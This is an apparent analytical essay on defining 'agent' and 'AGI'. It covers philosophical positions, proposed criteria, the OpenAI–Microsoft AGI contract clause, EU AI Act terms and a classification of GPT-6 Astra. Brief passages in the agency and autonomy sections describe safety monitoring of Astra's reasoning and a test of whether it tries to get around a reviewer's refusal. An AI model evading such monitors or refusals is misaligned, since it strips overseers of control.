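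But a legal agent is ordinarily a person or an organisation that can agree to act, owe duties and be held liable for breaking them. The coding agent has a similar role but can do none of these things, so someone who takes "agent" in its legal sense may expect loyalty that nobody has promised.

### What the word does in practice

Even if the coding agent is an agent, the word might still do harm, for example by leading users to trust the system too much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention research from the 1990s in which people applied social rules to computers even though they knew they weren't dealing with a person. An owner who thinks of the coding agent as something like an estate agent may expect it to warn her about a bad instruction, and so stop checking its work.

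Unchecked mistakes add up. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that makes a cake with 98% accuracy but puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. An agent that gets each step of a 20-step recipe right 98% of the time, independently of the other steps, will complete the whole recipe correctly only about 67% of the time.

Calling a system an agent can also shift blame. "The agent deleted the customer records" leaves out the company that built the system and the manager who gave it access. Companies that market their products as agents may benefit from this, even unintentionally. A better report would name the agent, the company and the manager: "The shop's coding agent, which runs on a model from company A, deleted the records after the manager gave it full access."

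Avoiding the word "agent" may hide what the system can do. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar complaint about people who dismiss language models as simple statistical processors. People who hold that view think most of the danger comes from users' inflated beliefs and should disappear once those beliefs are corrected, so they don't examine what the systems can actually do. A manager who has heard that the coding agent is only autocomplete may see no risk in giving it the password to the payment system. Calling it a "tool" can mislead in the same way, because people may not expect a tool to keep working after they leave.

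It is unclear how much of this depends on the word "agent". The research on social responses to computers didn't compare it with other names, and an owner might trust an "assistant" just as much. Premise 3 of the original argument is therefore plausible, at least for some listeners, but it needs its own evidence. In the meantime, the sensible course is to keep the word and explain what people are likely to get wrong, which is mainly how reliable the system is and who is responsible for it.

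### Wordings that each side could accept

Most of the parties could accept "agent" with some qualification. For each position, the table gives a wording that fits the coding agent, though the position's proponents might phrase it differently.

| Position | Acceptable wording |
|---|---|
| Davidson and other realists | "AI agent", as a technical term that implies nothing about beliefs or desires |
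| Dennett | "Agent", and even "it wants the tests to pass", if this helps to predict what it does |
| Frankfurt | "Agent", but not "person" |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | "So-called agent", with a note that it doesn't maintain itself or set its own norms |
| Critics who require goals of its own | "Agent acting on the owner's instructions" |
| Floridi and Sanders | "Agent", with a statement of what the observer took into account |
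| Dung | "Agent", followed by its profile on the five dimensions |
| List and Pettit | "Agent", if it has states that work as beliefs and goals and can act on them |
| Lawyers | "Software that acts for the shop", with the name of whoever is liable |

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* already provides a precedent for the realists' wording. It states that an AI agent "is not equivalent to a philosophical agent" and then applies the term across the field it surveys. Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to call a language model an automaton. They reserve "action" for what people do and "operation" for what machines do, and suggest "task" for work that either can carry out.

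Nearly everyone could accept describing the shop's software as "a software agent that repairs the invoicing program on the owner's instructions, for which the owner and the supplier are responsible". The description doesn't mention beliefs, feelings or a self, but a new employee would still learn from it that the software may change files while nobody is watching.

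## Writing a definition that others can apply

Two people can agree that the shop's software is an agent but disagree about whether it is an AGI agent, perhaps because one tests it on three kinds of work and the other on thirty. A usable definition specifies such choices in advance, so that people who judge the same system separately usually reach the same conclusion.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of work explication, which means replacing a vague term with a more exact one made for a purpose. One of his examples was "fish", an everyday word that once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower term that excludes whales, because the animals in the new group have far more in common.

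Carnap wanted a replacement to be similar to the old term, exact, fruitful and simple. These aims can conflict, and the zoologists gave up some similarity to gain fruitfulness. Defining AGI as "a program that beats the world chess champion" would be exact and simple, but so unlike what people mean by the term that it would be useless. An explication is better or worse for its purpose, rather than true or false, so its writer should state that purpose first.

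### Three users with different needs

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) lists four purposes that a definition of AGI might serve: deciding whether a given system qualifies, giving people a shared vocabulary, forecasting, and triggering protective action early. A definition that suits one purpose can be poor for another. For example, a definition used to decide which systems qualify might exclude one that reasons better than most adults but remembers nothing from one day to the next, even if that system already warrants protective action.

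A researcher who wants to compare an agent with next year's system needs a profile of its capabilities, and may not need a yes-or-no answer about whether it is AGI. If the researcher is forecasting, the definition should also refer to something with a measurable trend.

A regulator may want to cover the system even if it falls short of AGI, because it could do serious harm without any long-term memory. For this purpose, it is better for a definition to cover a few harmless systems than to miss a dangerous one. The regulator also needs a test that works before the system goes on sale.

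A contract drafter needs a definition that gives a yes or no on a particular date, because money or rights will change hands. False positives are as harmful as false negatives here, since each hurts one of the parties. Both parties have a reason to influence the verdict, so the contract must specify who decides.

### Five criteria and an audit

Aguilera Briones focuses on the first purpose, public verdicts on whether a system is AGI, and proposes judging how well each definition serves it by rating the definition high, partial or low on five criteria.

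| Criterion | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | It states a test whose result others could reproduce | It gives no way to fail |
| Generality | It fixes a broad set of domains in advance, or requires success on tasks the system wasn't prepared for | Whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks |
| Explicitness on autonomy | It states whether autonomy is required, excluded or graded | It doesn't mention autonomy |
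| Reference standard | It states precisely what the system must match | It leaves the standard open until the results are in |
| Procedural stability | Revisions have version numbers and apply only to later results | Someone can change the rule after seeing the results |

The third criterion rates how clearly a definition states how much independence a system needs. A definition that counts a system as AGI even if a person has to prompt every step can rate as high as one that requires full independence, because a judge can apply either. A judge can't apply a definition that leaves this requirement out.

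The ratings come with an audit that records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. The audit has no score, since an author's stake in the verdict doesn't make the definition false. But a buyer should know if the company that sells a system also wrote the test, marked it and can change the pass mark.

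The audit matters most to people who adopt a definition that someone else wrote. Aguilera Briones calls them definition-takers, and uses the term for countries, particularly in Latin America, that regulate AI by thresholds written abroad. Such a country needn't write every definition itself, but it should be able to examine the ones it adopts, dispute them and refuse a revision. A shop that signs a supplier's standard contract is in much the same position.

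### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones then tested the common argument that today's systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. The wording is a reconstruction, not a quotation. The table shows the ratings of five definitions and what happens to the argument under each.

| Definition | Operationalizability | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability | Does the argument succeed? |
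|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| OpenAI's Charter: better at most economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, the systems are "Emerging" |
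| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, they lack some abilities |
| Chollet's efficiency in learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

A sixth position holds that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable, so it gives no verdict.

The argument passed only under the performance-based definition in the first row. It sounds stronger than it is because the phrase "well-educated adult" comes from a much more demanding standard. An educated adult can write a report and remember its contents a week later. A system that writes better reports but forgets them outperforms the adult at writing reports, but doesn't match the adult's full range of abilities. Someone who makes the argument can compare only individual tasks, but should say so.

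The individual ratings may be unreliable, because one person chose the definitions, rated them and ran the test, and nobody has checked whether a second person would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and discloses a professional interest in wider use of the approach. The definition in the first row is the author's own composite, so its low ratings partly reflect the author's vague wording. A performance-based definition with 500 tasks fixed in advance would get much higher ratings.

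The verdicts also rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and newer models have improved so much on puzzles of this kind that the last row may need rechecking. The decision rules don't depend on that evidence. Anyone drafting a definition can give the rules to two colleagues and see where their ratings differ.

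### Threshold, scale or neutral name

Anyone defining "AGI agent" has to decide whether AGI is a threshold or a scale. *A Definition of AGI* treats it as a threshold, reached only at a score of 100%. By that definition, "an AGI agent that lacks some human abilities" is a contradiction.

*Real AGI*, a 2024 forum post, also sets a threshold. It reserves the term for "reasoning, reflective entities with autonomy and learning", where learning means continuous learning from experience. It argues that these abilities strengthen each other. For example, a system that can learn can keep the results of its slow reasoning instead of working them out again. A system with all the abilities except learning might therefore be much less capable than a count of its abilities suggests.

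The best argument for a threshold is that the abilities strengthen each other, which gives a reason to care about the whole set. This doesn't show where the threshold should be, though, because the abilities may strengthen each other gradually, with each addition helping and no sudden change at the last one. A threshold also matches what many people take "AGI" to mean, and it provides the yes-or-no test that a contract needs.

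If AGI is defined as a scale, "AGI agent with partial abilities" makes sense in the way that "beginner pianist" does. The "Emerging AGI" of Morris and colleagues is one such level. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and if he is right, there is little reason to reserve the name "AGI" for systems that have reached it. A scale also lets researchers describe existing systems. Its main drawback is that people drop the qualifying adjective. A seller whose product rates as "Emerging AGI" can advertise it as "AGI".

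Others would rather avoid the term "AGI". One reader of *Real AGI* liked its definition but advised giving it another name, because "AGI" already has too many competing definitions. The reader thought Holden Karnofsky's switch to "transformative AI" had made discussion much clearer. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says "powerful AI" instead because he thinks "AGI" sounds too much like science fiction.

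"General-purpose agent" would be a reasonable neutral name. It describes a system that acts and works in many domains, without implying human-level thought. But it drops the comparison with people, so an agent that did thirty kinds of work badly would qualify. In research, "AGI agent" is acceptable if the writer states that AGI is a scale and publishes the profile. In advertisements and contracts, where readers are likely to miss that explanation, "general-purpose agent" is safer.

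### When money depends on the word

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is difficult to apply. Suppose a system outperforms people in six of ten occupations, and those six earn 40% of all wages. It outperforms them at most work if we count occupations, but not if we count wages. The Charter also doesn't specify whether the system must have replaced workers or only be able to replace them, or how much supervision it may have.

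This wording apparently entered OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, and that it defines AGI in almost the same words as the Charter. If so, Huxiu was not quite right to complain that the contract never made clear what AGI was, since it had a definition, though apparently no workable test.

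Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through its later versions.

| Date | Test for AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | Must also be able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Contractual definition not published | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel |
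| April 2026 | None in the published terms | Nobody, since the terms use fixed dates |

News organisations learned of the profit test from a report in *The Information*. The Decoder describes it as an addition to the Charter-like definition. The test, as reported, was whether a system could generate the profit, so OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have had to earn the money first. That made the test much less exact than it appears, because two accountants could disagree by tens of billions of dollars about what a system might earn. Profit is also poor evidence of general intelligence. A narrow program might make a fortune by choosing advertisements unusually well, while a very general system might lose money because it was expensive to run or had strong competitors.

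Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025). Under their new agreement, several terms depended on the independent panel (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed it. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end at confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products now ran to 2032 and included models made after AGI, so the panel's verdict had become less important.

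In February 2026, the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the clause is no longer in effect, though the announcement doesn't mention AGI. Greg Brockman later told reporters that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement. Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents don't explain why the companies made the change.

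Fixed dates avoid the problem. Similarly, the shop owner could write a contract for the coding agent that
promises a bonus when the software correctly repairs 18 of 20 faults chosen by an outside programmer, rather than when the supplier delivers "an AGI agent".

A number alone doesn't solve the problem of who controls the test. At the end of November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of N words:

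perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)), summed over the N words

If the model gives every word that actually comes next a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The formula is exact, but the result depends on which text the tester uses and how the model divides it into tokens. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but nobody outside can verify them because they come from its internal code. The measure would do badly in the audit until outsiders can run the test, because only a company with a stake in the result could measure it.

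### The terms in EU law

Two terms in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, cover most of what "AGI" and "agents" refer to, though the Act does not regulate either under those names.

An "AI system" is, roughly, a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. It may or may not adapt after deployment. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The definition therefore covers the coding agent but probably not the scripted refund bot.

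The EU AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This definition applies regardless of how the developer puts the model on the market. So if a shop builds a refund agent on such a model, the model's developer still has the duties the Act sets for general-purpose models, however narrow the agent's permissions are.

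The Act doesn't put a number on "significant generality". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines added a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines treat a model that exceeds this threshold but only transcribes speech as too narrow. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities great enough to pose a systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the figure.

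Counting training operations suits a regulator because a developer can estimate the total before training begins. It would be a bad test for a researcher because it doesn't measure what the model can do. A developer with a more efficient training method could produce a model below the threshold that is as capable as one above it.

### A first draft

The draft definition below is for someone who has to decide whether a system is an AGI agent and defend that decision to others. It treats AGI as a matter of degree.

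1. **System.** The verdict applies to a named model version with its harness, tools and permissions, on a stated date.
2. **Agency.** The system can change something outside the conversation, chooses its next step in light of earlier results, and keeps track of its goal until the job ends. When the tester disables a tool it normally uses but leaves another permitted route open, it finds that route in at least 8 of 10 jobs.
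3. **Breadth.** The seller names three domains that differ in structure and type of objective. In each, the system scores at least as well as the median skilled adult on 20 unpublished tasks that take such a person about an hour, with the same tools.
4. **Independence.** A person may set the goal, answer questions and approve actions. A task counts as failed if a person had to notice and correct a mistake.
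5. **Profile.** On tests of Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties, the system outperforms at least half of a representative sample of 500 adults in three or more faculties, and fewer than 2% of them in at least one. An untested faculty counts as neither present nor missing.
6. **Evidence.** The tester repeats half the tasks in altered form. The system's success rate on these may be at most 10 percentage points lower than on the originals.
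7. **Limits.** The label implies nothing about beliefs, feelings or legal responsibility.
8. **Control.** The tester has no financial interest in the verdict. Every revision of the definition has a version number and applies only to later tests.

The possible verdicts are "yes", "no" and "not established". The last one applies when nobody has run the necessary tests.

Another drafter could choose most of the thresholds differently, but the 2% in clause 5 needs an explanation. The clause says a system lacks an ability only if it falls in the bottom 2% of adults, because people's abilities are uneven too. If the ten faculties were independent, about 65% of ordinary adults (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would fall in the bottom 10% for at least one of them, so a 10% threshold would hardly distinguish a machine from its users. A 2% threshold lowers that share to about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The true shares are probably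 lower, because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others.

Clause 5 also can't work fully yet, because several of the faculties lack good tests and a judge will have to mark them as untested.

### Three borderline systems

**The refund agent on a general model** chooses its own steps, so it may well pass clause 2, but it fails clause 3 because its permissions limit it to one domain. The verdict is "no", which is right for the system as deployed. If the owner adds tools for bookkeeping and ordering stock, clause 1 requires a new verdict.

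Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco gift shop, works on stock, decoration and hiring, which plausibly cover three domains. But nobody has compared its work in each domain with that of skilled adults, and the dismissal case would count as a failure under clause 4 because Andon's staff had to point out the problem. The verdict of "not established" also seems right, because neither the shop's losses nor Luna's range of duties shows how its work compares with that of skilled adults.

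A seller bundles three specialist programs behind one chat window: one translates contracts, one finds faulty goods in photographs and one schedules deliveries. A small language model reads each request, chooses a program and tries another if the first fails. The seller has also trained the bundle to pass the available tests of perception, generation and attention. The bundle learns nothing from experience, so it has the gap that clause 5 requires.

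The draft gives the wrong answer, "yes", for the bundle. The bundle can't plan a budget, settle a staff rota or do anything else outside its three specialities. The error comes from clause 3, which lets the seller name all the domains. Under Aguilera Briones's rules, the draft would rate only partial on generality for that reason.

The revised clause adds a test that the seller can't choose:

> **Breadth, version 2.** The system reaches the same standard in three domains that the seller names and in at least one of five others. After the seller submits the system, the tester draws those five at random from a published list of 20 domains. Each version of the system gets one attempt.

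The bundle now fails because it isn't competent in any of the 17 remaining domains. A broader agent that is competent in four of them would pass about 79% of the time, since the chance that none of the five drawn domains is among its four is C(13,5)/C(17,5) = 1,287/6,188, or about 21%. The verdicts on the refund agent and Luna don't change.

Even with this revision, a seller who concealed a fourth specialist program would have a 5/17 chance (29%) of passing. Drawing eight domains instead of five would let the broader agent pass about 95% of the time, but would raise that seller's chance to 47%. Eight suits a regulator who mainly fears missing a capable system, while five suits a contract drafter who expects the seller to exploit any weakness.

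## Classifying GPT-6 Astra step by step

Within four days of GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026, two executives had linked it to the arrival of AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day.

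The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. Both had hinted at tests elsewhere, and a system could pass either one and fail the other. In March, Huang had accepted a podcaster's test of whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion, and added that the company needn't stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). According to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), Huang's September post didn't mention this test. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "blurry" and said the real question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, however its memory works.

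The verdicts below apply only to GPT-6 Astra and rest on evidence from the weeks after its launch. Any later or unreleased model would need its own verdict. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI has since abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Days after Astra's launch, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

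### One model with two scores

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same model, so the gap can't be due to its weights. ARC Prize's standard harness, which produced the lower score, keeps only the notes Astra writes. If Astra works out on move 12 that a red cell opens a door but doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again on move 13. The Provider Adapter, the harness that produced the higher score, would keep that reasoning, though in a form ARC Prize can't read.

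ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six reasoning-effort settings. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the adapter. Where Astra solved the same game at the same setting with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. Evidently, much of Astra's effort in the standard runs went into recovering what it had already worked out.

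The standard score is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with this interface, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. Many reports instead compared 99.9% with 7.8%, including one by TNW, which later published the correction *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter score is more useful to someone who will run Astra with OpenAI's own memory features.

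The finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels also came from the adapter runs. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public and included only those who completed each level, which made it harder to beat. Action counts don't measure cost, however. Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

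Other models may gain as much from a better harness. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, say it raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. They probably used the public games, since the others are private. If the gain holds up on private games, near-perfect scores will be weak evidence that Astra is unlike earlier models.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score proves AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games cover only tasks with fixed rules and definite goals. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which makes solving them that way necessary for AGI but not sufficient. A score of 62.7% doesn't meet that condition, although ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone.

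### Agency

This section classifies Astra in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding and computer work, with access to a browser and desktop software. This system meets most of the practical standard for an agent. It can change things outside the conversation, for example by filling in forms and updating customer records. It also chooses its next step based on earlier results. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. It did this in a different harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code.

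OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds that the model can answer side questions and accept new requirements without losing track of the original job. This is the company's own description, but Astra could hardly have finished long games without keeping track of a goal.

The evidence is weakest on what Astra does when its usual actions stop working. The drafted definition includes a test for this, in which the tester disables a tool but leaves another permitted route open. OpenAI reports a related test in which an automatic reviewer refused an action. Astra never tried to get around the refusal, even when the task was otherwise impossible. That is good behaviour, but it doesn't show how well Astra finds a permitted alternative. It is reasonable to call Astra an agent, though this one test still needs to be done.

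### Generality

Astra works in domains that have little in common. Axios lists demonstrations in which it formatted a legal contract, laid out a circuit board, built a 3D city and drafted a tax return. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show only that Astra can do each task at least once. The benchmark results give a better idea of how often it succeeds.

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score | Who reported it |
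|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Expert-level mathematics | 97.6% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer tasks, with partial credit | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% | OpenAI |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows across several applications | 41.4% | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 62.7% or 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 61 | Artificial Analysis |

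The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished 73 tasks out of 100. An agent that did three-quarters of every task and finished none would score 75%. OpenAI also used a subset of tasks that work without internet access. On AutomationBench, Astra scored more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%, but it still earned less than half of the available marks.

OpenAI reports the best score from any effort setting, which probably explains why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score changed before publication. Live Science describes an early draft of the announcement that gave 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize lists 98.6% for the maximum effort setting and 99.9% for a lower one, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. The researchers who complained about the change still have a point, because a customer who picks one setting in advance won't always get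 the best result.

The Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, barely changed from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Live Science also presents this as contradicting OpenAI's results, but OpenAI's own table includes almost the same figures, 60.9 for Sol and 61.2 for Astra. A combined score doesn't show that Astra improved greatly on some tests and got worse on others, including customer service and scientific programming.

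Astra is at least G.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it works in domains that need different abilities. Its performance level in each domain is harder to establish, because OpenAI's results compare Astra with other models rather than with the median skilled adult. A score of 59.3% on an exam could be far above or far below that adult's score.

High scores may also not carry over to new tasks. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen old flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The drop doesn't measure memorisation, because some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules and the rest may be harder than the old ones. But it does show that a perfect score on a published test can't be taken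 as the success rate on new tasks.

### Cognitive profile

The profile below uses Google DeepMind's ten faculties. "Not tested" means neither OpenAI's launch results nor ARC Prize's analysis includes a direct test of the faculty. "Fell short" means Astra often failed a test, though people might often fail it too.

| Faculty | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 92.7% on locating items on a screen | Hearing |
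| Generation | 95.9% on rebuilding 3D objects in design code | Speech and physical movement |
| Attention | At least 96.3% on finding one of eight similar passages in very long texts | Ignoring distractions as well as people do |
| Learning | Learned new games in fewer actions than the median person, with the adapter | Improving from one job to the next |
| Memory | Kept useful notes during a game | Recalling facts and events days later |
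| Reasoning | 97.6% on expert mathematics and 95.0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Comparison with a representative sample of adults |
| Metacognition | Fell short: a hallucination rate of 51% on Artificial Analysis's test, down from 92% for Sol | Judging its own knowledge as well as people do |
| Executive functions | Planned long sequences of moves in games | Carrying out a plan weeks later |
| Problem solving | Fell short: 41.4% on AutomationBench | Skilled adults' scores on the same workflows |
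| Social cognition | No direct test | Working out what other people know and want |

OpenAI's own test gave a hallucination rate of only 4.2%. The two tests evidently measure different things, so a profile should name the test alongside any hallucination rate.

Memory is the most important entry because both critics and supporters treat it as Astra's clearest gap. ARC Prize says the standard harness keeps notes only within a single game. Astra therefore could not use its shorthand in the next game.

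Codex now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search what it read earlier. OpenAI presents this as a way to get through long sessions. To find out whether something similar works between jobs, a tester could give Astra an instruction on Monday, save the notes, and check on Friday whether Astra still follows the instruction. The model itself lacks lasting memory, but the whole system is classified as "not tested" for it until someone runs such a test.

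### Autonomy

The way Astra works puts its user somewhere between a consultant and an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale. According to OpenAI, Astra fills routine gaps in its instructions from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue with other parts of the job while it waits. If nobody answers, it makes sensible assumptions, but it waits for the user before making a consequential decision.

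OpenAI also lets the public version do less than the model can. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, but the released version refuses to write working attacks. Monitoring software checks its reasoning and actions. If it detects a possible breach, a user in ChatGPT or Codex may have to review the action, while a job running through the API stops.

It is less clear what Astra can do alone. Mollick's example of a job that lasted days doesn't include a success rate. OpenAI's figure of roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task is how long Astra took, not how long a skilled person would take, so it isn't a time horizon. The most useful missing figure is how often a person has to notice and correct Astra's mistakes.

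According to Roytburg, the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours, which he offered as a reason to doubt that AGI had arrived. This is fair evidence about GPT-5.6 and close to what is needed for Astra. But Astra is faster and better at using computers, so someone would have to repeat the test with Astra.

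### Why the published verdicts differ

The AGI Society compared the evidence on Astra with a long list of proposed tests. The tests include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from its design, and Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. According to Diario TI, it concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. This leaves the claim unestablished but doesn't refute it, since missing test results aren't evidence of failure.

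*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a report by the research firm Forrester, classifies GPT-6 Astra as AGI. It uses the firm's August 2025 definition of AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Forrester's analysts expect AGI to arrive in four stages and place Astra in the first, "competent AGI". They think Astra can clearly build tools, but that it retains what it learns for only one session and collaborates unreliably.

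"Competent" means much less here than in *Levels of AGI*, where it requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Forrester's first stage requires only effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision". This is hard to reconcile with Forrester's general definition, which refers to several domains. A good coding agent that did nothing else might reach the first stage but would be narrow on the generality scale.

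Forrester's account of the evidence also needs a correction. It mentions Astra's 62.7% score alongside the Python libraries Astra wrote during the games, but the two came from different runs. ARC Prize observed the libraries in the PRO-LONG harness, where Astra could run code.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, rejected Huang's claim. According to the business magazine Expansión, he argued that announcing AGI without defining it muddies the debate, and that Astra falls short of conventional definitions because progress in areas such as programming doesn't show general ability. He also pointed to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI.

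*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. According to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, Marcus wrote at Astra's launch that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten as far as he knew. Astra's results on puzzle games don't settle whether it can do the video-game task, because a grid puzzle is much simpler than most commercial games.

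A reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that tasks 7 to 9 require writing or scientific discoveries worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, which very few people could manage. The pass mark strengthens this objection, because a system may fail only two tasks and so must succeed at at least one of those three. Passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as Marcus and Brundage presented it, but failing is weak evidence against it because nearly every well-educated adult would also fail.

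Forrester accuses critics of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence. The dates don't support this in Marcus's case, since he made the bet at the end of 2024 and contributed to *A Definition of AGI* in 2025, long before Astra. But his two standards differ greatly in difficulty, and it would help if he said which one he is using when he denies that a system is AGI.

Most of the disagreement between Forrester and Marcus therefore comes from definitions. Forrester accepts that Astra's learning doesn't outlast a session and that Astra needs close supervision, but Forrester's first stage allows for both. Brockman's disagreement with people who say Astra can't really learn is partly factual. He thinks written notes have gone "unreasonably far" as a substitute for memory in the weights, and the Monday-to-Friday test could show whether they are an adequate one.

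Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two Australian researchers whose views illustrate the same difference. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicts that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a factual claim that people can check by giving Astra and eight-year-olds the same tasks. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. No result from Astra could answer her objection, which supports withholding a verdict more than concluding that Astra isn't AGI.

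### The verdict under each definition

The table applies each standard as written, so "not established" means that the evidence above doesn't settle the matter either way.

| Definition or test | Verdict on Astra | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not established | No comparison with workers across most occupations |
| Huang in March: can build a $1 billion company | Not established | Nobody has shown it doing so |
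| Brockman: learns from its users and adapts to them | Not established | It adapts during a job, but lasting adaptation is untested |
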